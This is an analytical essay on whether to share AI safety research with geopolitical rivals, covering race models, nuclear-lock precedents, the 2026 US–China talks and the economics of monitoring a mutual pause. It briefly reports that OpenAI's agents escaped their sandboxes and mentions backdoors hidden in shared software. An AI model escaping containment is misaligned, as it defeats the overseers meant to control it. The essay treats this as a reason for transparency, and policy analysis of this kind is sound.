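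Blocking distillation and theft helps by slowing the rival's capability gains, but extending the same secrecy to safety research would withhold the only part of the leader's work that makes the rival less dangerous. A laboratory can keep its weights and training methods secret and still publish how it contains and monitors its agents.

### What rivals can safely share

Governments worry that working with a rival on AI safety will also help it in other ways. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers. Joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the home country, reveal sensitive information about the home country's other technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

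| Area | Example | Main dangers in sharing | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may see secret hardware or security systems, and a backdoor could hide cheating | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries may bend the standards to suit themselves | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or software for safety experiments | A partner could use them to build dangerous models, or tamper with them | Harder |
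| Evaluations | Testing whether a model helps to build biological weapons | The tests may reveal national security information | Harder |

Verification is easier because it confirms a claim one side has already made, so it need not teach the other side anything new. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The researchers suggest guarding against backdoors by developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

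Protocols mostly contain widely known information, so countries could, for example, agree on a standard for protecting model weights while each keeps its own security system secret, as they already do with encryption standards. Sharing such a standard helps a government worried about theft, because a third party is less likely to steal a dangerous model from a rival whose weights are secure.

The areas where cooperation is easier would lower the rival's hazard less directly than some others. A common definition of an incident makes models safer only if a developer learns something from a report and changes its practices. Training methods that make models do what people intend would have a more direct effect, but they fall outside the four areas, and the researchers give RLHF as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance. They say cooperation in the harder areas needs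 more care, but they don't say rivals should avoid it.

### The precedent of nuclear locks

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anybody from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both sides saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were so simple that American officials could explain them without revealing anything important about their weapons.

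In a 2024 study summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared this case with later attempts. He found that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. A country can explain the idea of a simple lock in a conversation, but more complex safety and security systems require engineers from both sides to work together closely, and each side risks revealing secrets.

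The attempts with China and Pakistan went worse. According to RAND, circumstances tended to favour sharing with both countries, but their experts had no history of working with the Americans, which got in the way. American officials also feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, so the locks would increase the overall danger.

Rivals can also lose trust in each other after they begin to cooperate. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing ten years ago. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, but without their governments' official involvement.

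A rival can read a paper about monitoring AI agents and try the method the same week, but testing a model for dangerous biology may require specialists to discuss which questions matter and why. Unlike a lock on a bomb, which does not make the bomb more powerful, some safety techniques make an AI model more useful.

### The objection that safety speeds the rival up

RAND describes several ways safety work can help a competitor. Developers can use RLHF to train a model in Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as in values Americans would support. A test that measures hacking ability can become training material for hacking. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is meant to help people check that a system is safe, but in a few cases its discoveries have led to more efficient model designs. Such designs would particularly help developers who are short of chips, as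 Chinese developers are.

A safety technique can increase the hazard from a rival if it also speeds up the rival's progress enough. Suppose again that the hazard from the best models doubles every six months as they become more capable. A technique that makes a rival's systems 10 percent less dangerous at every level of ability still lowers the hazard if it speeds the rival up by less than about four weeks. A technique that halves the danger lowers the hazard if it speeds the rival up by less than six months. By this calculation, most safety methods would lower the hazard, since few seem likely to save a laboratory weeks. RLHF might be an exception, but Chinese companies already have it.

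The arithmetic covers only the risk of catastrophe. A rival that moves forward by three weeks also shortens the leader's lead by three weeks, which matters to a government that fears domination or planned to use that time for a pause.

RAND is also concerned that sharing safety techniques ("seatbelts and brakes") might encourage Chinese organisations to put AI into weapons or power grids where they would not have trusted it before. If a technique makes each use of AI 30 percent less dangerous, a rival that responds with 43 percent more uses faces about the same total risk as before. The worry about Pakistan's weapons was of this type. With AI, the problem seems most serious in military systems, where unreliability is one of the main things that keeps armies from using AI more.

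RAND partly accepts the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but thinks a lead of a few months could still be important, especially if AI progress accelerates. The objection weakens the case for sharing techniques as well as the case for withholding them. If China would have found a method six months later, sharing it gives China only six months of extra capability and the world only six months of extra safety.

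RAND's solution is to concentrate on non-technical subjects, such as risk management, incident reporting and red lines (agreed thresholds at which a system's dangerous abilities call for greater concern). A leader can go further and sort its techniques by how much they teach a rival about building a stronger model. Better sandboxes, records of what agents do and descriptions of past failures teach little, but interpretability results and tests for dangerous abilities deserve a closer look before publication.

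### Countries with no frontier developer

Britain has no frontier company of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American. British safety spending therefore reduces British deaths only if developers in other countries use the results. American adoption counts as transfer here as much as Chinese adoption does, and it would do more good as long as American developers create most of the hazard.

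Spending on safety research can still be worthwhile. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Suppose Britain spent that much on a similar body and valued each life at $5 million, half the American figure. The benefit would match the cost if the research saved 17 British lives on average. With 69 million people at risk, the research would have to lower the worldwide probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 4 million. If the total risk is 2 percent, that is about one part in 80,000 of it. If the chain succeeds only one time in three, the research has to remove one part in 27,000 when it does succeed.

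Those thresholds are low, but the ministry has to count only what Britain adds. American companies would probably have discovered many of the same techniques, and in those cases British research only brings the benefit forward by some months. Britain adds more by funding work that companies neglect because it earns them nothing.

Safety institutes have shared testing tools across borders. The UK's AI safety institute built Inspect, a software framework for evaluating models, and the international network of AI safety institutes used it in a pilot testing exercise, together with a Singaporean tool called Moonshot. Revealing sensitive national information is one of the main dangers of sharing infrastructure, but Bucknall and colleagues think high-level frameworks like these probably avoid it. The UK also led the first international scientific report on AI safety, to which 30 countries contributed,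 including the United States and China.

A tool from a small country may also be easier for both superpowers to accept, since neither has to adopt its rival's product. There is little evidence for this. The network's use of Inspect shows that friendly governments will adopt it, but no Chinese developer is known to rely on it. British testers have examined Kimi K3, but Moonshot AI would have to act on their findings for Chinese systems to become safer.

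A small country acting alone will stop spending early because it counts so few of the lives saved. By sharing the cost, a group of small countries could justify a budget that none of them could justify alone. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on ways to verify them.

### What the 2026 talks settled

In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks with China, described the transfer of AI practices as one-way. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said the United States would put in its own best practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". He also doubted that the talks would be happening if China were ahead.

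CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that during President Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on faster work towards military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs. The two governments had proposed the channel before the summit. Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) describes its purpose as flagging incidents that threaten national security.

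A warning about an incident can transfer safety knowledge if it is detailed enough. If Beijing had learned within hours how OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes in July, Chinese laboratories could have checked their own sandboxes for the same weakness. A warning only that something has gone wrong would help a government respond to an attack, but its engineers would learn nothing from it.

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to promising to share safety techniques, though Bessent was only stating an expectation in a speech.

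The summit added little that a laboratory could use. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without going into what it means. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That widens a 2024 agreement between the two countries about nuclear weapons, but it restricts how armies use AI without sharing any method for making AI safer.

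Trump and Xi still disagree about how far to go, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the major unresolved disputes, and the United States tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting.

Bessent's phrase about testing could mean comparing procedures or exchanging the tests themselves. The governments could compare how long before release a company should test a model and who should see the results. An American executive order in June already set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with a new model before release, and the Shanghai framework also requires tests before release. Bucknall and colleagues would class these procedures as protocols, which are among the easier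 things to share. Exchanging the tests would do more to help a Chinese laboratory find a dangerous ability in its own models, but it could also reveal what American weapons experts know. The public accounts of the talks mention no test or technique that either side has agreed to hand over. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

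## How a rival's risk depends on what the home country does

The rival's government and companies watch the home country when they choose how fast to go and how much care to take, so the rival's risk is not fixed, as the waste argument assumes. Even a small response changes the value of a domestic programme. In the low-risk example, with a 10 percent risk at home and 5 percent abroad, a programme that cuts the home risk to 9 percent lowers the total by 0.95 percentage points. If the rival then takes more care and its risk falls to 4.5 percent, the total falls by 1.4 points. If the rival instead cuts corners and its risk rises to about 6 percent, the total stays about the same.

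### Why a leader cuts corners

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a model that many later studies of AI races extend. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

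A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at an enmity of 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by dropping its level to just under 0.2. That would give it almost a 20 percent chance of winning without a disaster, which it would prefer to losing. So the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3. The follower could then win only by taking no precautions, and would gain nothing. The leader wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

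With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.6. The follower could still win by dropping to 0.3, but it already gets half the value of the leader's success, which is also 0.3. The risk is then 40 percent. In general the leader's safety level is

$$s_{top} = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

where Δ is its lead, and once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

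The follower in this example never builds an AI, so its incidence share is zero. But without a follower the leader would have no reason to skimp on safety, so the follower's removal share is the full 70 points. A government that counted only where the disaster started would miss the rival's part in it.

The model also gives a reason to fund safety research at home. If research halved how much the leader's precautions slow it down, the leader could raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6 without letting the follower past. The risk would then fall from 70 to 40 percent, even if the follower never used the research.

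Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over random team capabilities. If the range of capabilities equals the speed a team gives up to be completely safe, enmity is 1 and every team knows every team's capability, the average risk is 67 percent with two teams, 75 percent with three and 83 percent with five. In this model, a country with no frontier developer would therefore add to the danger by entering the race, even if it had little chance of winning.

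Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the 67 percent to 42 percent. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) suggest in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that companies could get this effect by pledging part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half and the losers value those causes as much as their own profits, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5. Governments could similarly promise to share the gains, but a country with dominant AI could break its promise. Bova and colleagues note the same problem with companies.

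### What each side knows about the other

In Armstrong's model, the race is safer when teams know less about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1, and a range of capabilities twice as large as the capability a team gives up to be completely safe, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both know both, because teams that find out they are close take the largest risks.

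*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by allowing for luck. Its two states choose safety levels in the same way, but the higher score only makes winning more likely, by an amount that depends on what the paper calls decisiveness. If the scores differ by 0.3, the leader wins 57 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 95 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners a little then raises the chance of winning by much more.

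Publishing both sides' capabilities makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but makes them cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is very decisive. Armstrong's model is the extreme case of a decisive race, because the better score always wins.

The Manhattan Project is a historical example of how uncertainty about a rival's progress can discourage delay. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. The United States pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

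This year's estimates of the American lead in AI disagree widely. If the lead is long, publishing good evidence of it, perhaps from the testing that governments already pay for, could calm both sides, provided the AI race is not highly decisive. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, races are more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Training larger versions of existing models looks like that, though nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is.

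Their third finding is that when the loser's carelessness can also cause the disaster, as under the both-finish assumption, a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's. They attribute this to safety being a public good. If Washington and Beijing both accepted the waste argument and cut their safety budgets, each would become more likely to cause the disaster the other fears.

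### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A country that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A country that wins after pausing causes none, but loses 0.15 of its score by pausing.

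Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe causes a loss of C. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and equals 1 if the winner takes everything. The uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence is σ, and a larger σ gives the laggard a better chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues call the four possible outcomes Preemption (both race), Trust (both would prefer a mutual pause but each fears that the other will race), Subversion (the leader pauses and the laggard races) and Safe Harmony (both pause). The table uses their formulas to show how large C has to be for each outcome in a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1.

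| Frontrunner's lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Subversion requires two conditions. The frontrunner must fear catastrophe enough to pause even though the laggard is racing:

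$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)(1-P)-1$$

The laggard must fear it too little to pause even though the frontrunner has:

$$C < \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,P-1$$

Here s is 0.85, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. P is the frontrunner's chance of winning if both countries do the same thing, and B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much racing helps against a rival that pauses. Both conditions can hold only if the lead exceeds about 0.13, a little less than the 0.15 a country loses by pausing. A frontrunner with a smaller lead would give up its position by pausing, so it keeps racing until C is much higher.

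In the model, a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 wins 88 percent of the time if both race. The risk of catastrophe is then 15 percent, of which 13.2 points come from the frontrunner and 1.8 from the laggard. If only the frontrunner pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent, which is the outcome opponents of pacing warn about. The laggard's part of the risk rises to 5.7 points, but the total falls to 5.7 percent because the frontrunner's part disappears.

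The leader's citizens are therefore less likely to die in a catastrophe but more likely to live under a victorious rival, whose chance of a safe win rises from 10 to 32 percent. In this example, a government that fears only catastrophe should pause, but one that fears domination might not.

The fall to 5.7 percent depends on the assumption that the race and the danger end once one country has superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the losing country might continue development. They also leave out the option of continuing development with more attention to safety, which they expect to be rational only in narrow circumstances. Ordinary safety spending is closest to that option, so their results apply to pacing rather than to such spending.

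*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 study of similar races, finds that a laggard does not use a risky technology before catching up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

### How much the rival's own fear matters

In the table, a laggard that is 0.2 behind agrees to a mutual pause only if it considers a catastrophe at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. A smaller prize lowers that threshold, for example to 2.2 if the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1.

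The probability of a catastrophe matters as much as the size of the loss. Suppose the laggard's government believes that racing carries a 5 percent risk instead of 15 percent, while the speed gained by racing stays the same. It would then pause only if it considered a catastrophe nearly 13 times as bad as winning is good. A government that funded convincing evidence of the danger, and so raised its rival's estimate from 5 to 15 percent, would make a pause far easier for that rival to accept. Detailed public accounts of failures, such as the investigations of OpenAI's agents, might help raise that estimate.

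Roussel and colleagues argue that fear is growing. They cite open letters by AI researchers, American polls, the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023 and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. Most of this evidence is American or British, so officials in Washington can learn little from it about how much risk the leaders in Beijing would accept to win, which is what the laggard's decision depends on.

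### What people did in a simulated race

These models assume that governments choose by calculation, whereas Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each player ran a company in a race against one other player and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more in that round, whatever the opponent did. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

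The player who had gone furthest won a £2 prize. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered predictions that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that people who liked to gamble would choose Unsafe more often. Neither prediction was correct. The failure of the first is a reason not to expect fear of a higher risk to make people much more careful.

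The result in the paper's title comes from an analysis that the researchers added afterwards. In the fullest version of that analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, which would move a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant in a version that leaves out each player's opening move (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction.

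The opponent's last move was a better predictor. When the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe too were about 80 percent higher, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. This association appears in every version of the main analysis, but it doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because both depend on what happened earlier in the race.

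Very little of this carries over directly to states. A government decides over years, with advisers and domestic rivals, and it risks far more than a £2 prize. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everybody. A state that cuts corners on safety passes most of the danger to foreigners, which might make it more reckless than the players were. The experiment supports only a modest conclusion, that people tend to match a rival's carelessness even when they bear the risk themselves. If officials behave similarly, visible care at home should make care abroad somewhat more likely.

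### Whether racing provokes racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a country that races makes its rival race too. By racing they mean speeding up development mainly to be first to reach AGI, which is AI that matches the most competent humans at every mental task. They start with the values an advocate of racing might assign to each outcome and revise them in two steps.

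| Value to one country | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the extra danger of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and both end up with 2 instead of 3. The bottom row reflects doubts about the prize. Progress may come in small steps, so a short lead gives little power over others, and a losing rival can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres.

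Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but the bottom row of their table supports this less than they suggest. In that row, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, and racing is better if the rival races. So a government that thought it had no influence over its rival would still race if it saw any chance that the rival would.

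The case against racing therefore depends on how much the country can influence its rival. Suppose racing makes the rival certain to race, which gives the country a value of 1. Holding back is better if it gives more than a one in three chance that the rival will hold back too, since a one in three chance of 3 is worth 1 on average. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their values means much, so the one in three threshold is an illustration.

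They expect the home country to influence its rival because racing convinces the rival that mutual restraint is impossible and that it must race too to avoid domination. In 2025 they thought no race had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China still did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urged the United States not to provoke it.

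The usual reply is that a determined rival will race regardless. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute uses the example of Alibaba, whose head had already announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, when public figures called for a ban on it in October 2025. If a rival will race regardless, the argument goes, most of the danger exists whatever the home country does, so racing adds only a little risk and greatly reduces the chance of domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it unrealistic for a country to be certain that its rival will race regardless, and they take no position on what it should do if it is certain.

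One company's plan does not show what the Chinese government would do if the United States held back. The United States has not done so, and Anthropic's six-week delay was much too small to test how China would respond. Even a rival determined to build advanced AI can take more or less care, and if it depends on copying the leader, it will slow down when the leader does.

Policies meant to win the AI race can provoke a rival into moving faster. Safety spending is much less likely to do so, since a better safety test of an American model gives Beijing no reason to hurry. A ministry that subsidises faster AI development should count any extra foreign risk it provokes as a harm of the subsidy.

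A country can also influence a rival's choices through threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal in which each power would sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, so that neither would start one. They think this might work for a while but not permanently, since better chips and algorithms would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. If projects became hard to sabotage by hacking, countries could only threaten missile strikes, and the policy could then raise the risk of nuclear war. A race to AGI would also raise that risk, and they could not determine which would raise it more.

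### What a mutual pause would achieve

An agreement is the most direct way to lower the rival's part of the risk. Gan calculates the effect of a mutual pause in which both countries stop capability research but continue safety research. If the first arrival ends the danger, a 12-month pause lowers the risk from 80 percent in a race to 27 percent.

The leader could get almost the same result alone, since a 12-month unilateral pause leaves the risk at 29 percent. The agreement matters because it allows a longer pause. The leader loses its lead if it pauses alone for more than 12 months, but a mutual pause keeps the gap between the two countries fixed. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7 percent, and a 36-month one lowers it to 2.3 percent. If both countries still have to finish, a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79 percent, because most of the follower's danger still lies ahead.

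When the danger is lower, a mutual pause adds even less at 12 months. If the leader's full-speed risk is 10 percent and every hazard shrinks in proportion, a unilateral pause leaves a 2.6 percent risk and a mutual pause leaves 2.4 percent.

### Why an agreement runs out

In Gan's example, each country does better if both pause than if both race, and better still if it cheats while the other pauses. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered secret advance 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. These numbers come from assumed values for survival and strategic control, and from assumed catastrophe risks of 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do.

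Monitoring makes cheating less attractive. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32 percent chance of being caught lowers the value of cheating to 2.5. But inspectors must detect the cheating before the cheat catches up with the leader, and the less time that takes, the more intensively they must look.

The longer the pause lasts, the sooner a follower that starts a secret programme can catch up with the leader, because computing power keeps growing while the leader's systems do not improve. Computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts in month 18 has eight times as much as one that starts immediately, and its research runs 2.8 times as fast. The visible gap between the countries is unchanged during the pause.

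| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperation after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Monitoring costs more than that once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

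The agreement can be extended to month 25.5 if the follower also promises to do as much safety research as the leader and inspectors check this along with the pause. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, matching the leader's research cuts the remaining risk by about a third. This makes cooperation more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement further, to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement. If restarting after a discovery takes two months, the agreement shortens to 10.9 months. Even the longest of these agreements is much shorter than the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, in the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China.

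The agreement's length also depends on how much of its progress the follower copies. It lasts 18.9 months if copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, 8 months at 61 percent, and 2.5 months at 41 percent. Parrack's estimate of Chinese research speed implies a catch-up time of about seven months, barely above the 6.9-month minimum, so the agreement would end almost as soon as it began. Two equally capable countries could sustain an agreement for about a year, but only if a country that cheated would need a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage. If a 6-month lead were enough, they could not sustain an agreement at all.

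The 18.9 months should not be combined with the fall from 80 to 27 percent, because the game assumes much milder dangers than the simulation. Under the simulation's risks, a race at the start of the pause is so deadly that the leader would rather wait than restart. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research. Before then, no amount of monitoring would deter a secret advance. At the usual monitoring cost, the agreement holds only until month 10.4.

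Gan finds that even where an agreement is possible, both countries racing remains a stable outcome, so they must trust each other enough to begin cooperating. The minimum monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable on average still leaves a cheating country a 68 percent chance of success, which would alarm defence ministries.

*The IAEA Solution*, a study of similar races, describes another kind of pact, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses something by breaking it. For AI, the leader might offer medical or scientific results, which would also make winning matter less to the laggard.

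A government can improve the terms of an agreement before it has a partner. Cheaper ways to check what a data centre is doing would extend the pause in Gan's example by about 13 months, and an American laboratory could develop them without Beijing's permission. This domestic safety spending would mainly reduce the risk from abroad, but it would save no lives if the two governments never signed an agreement.
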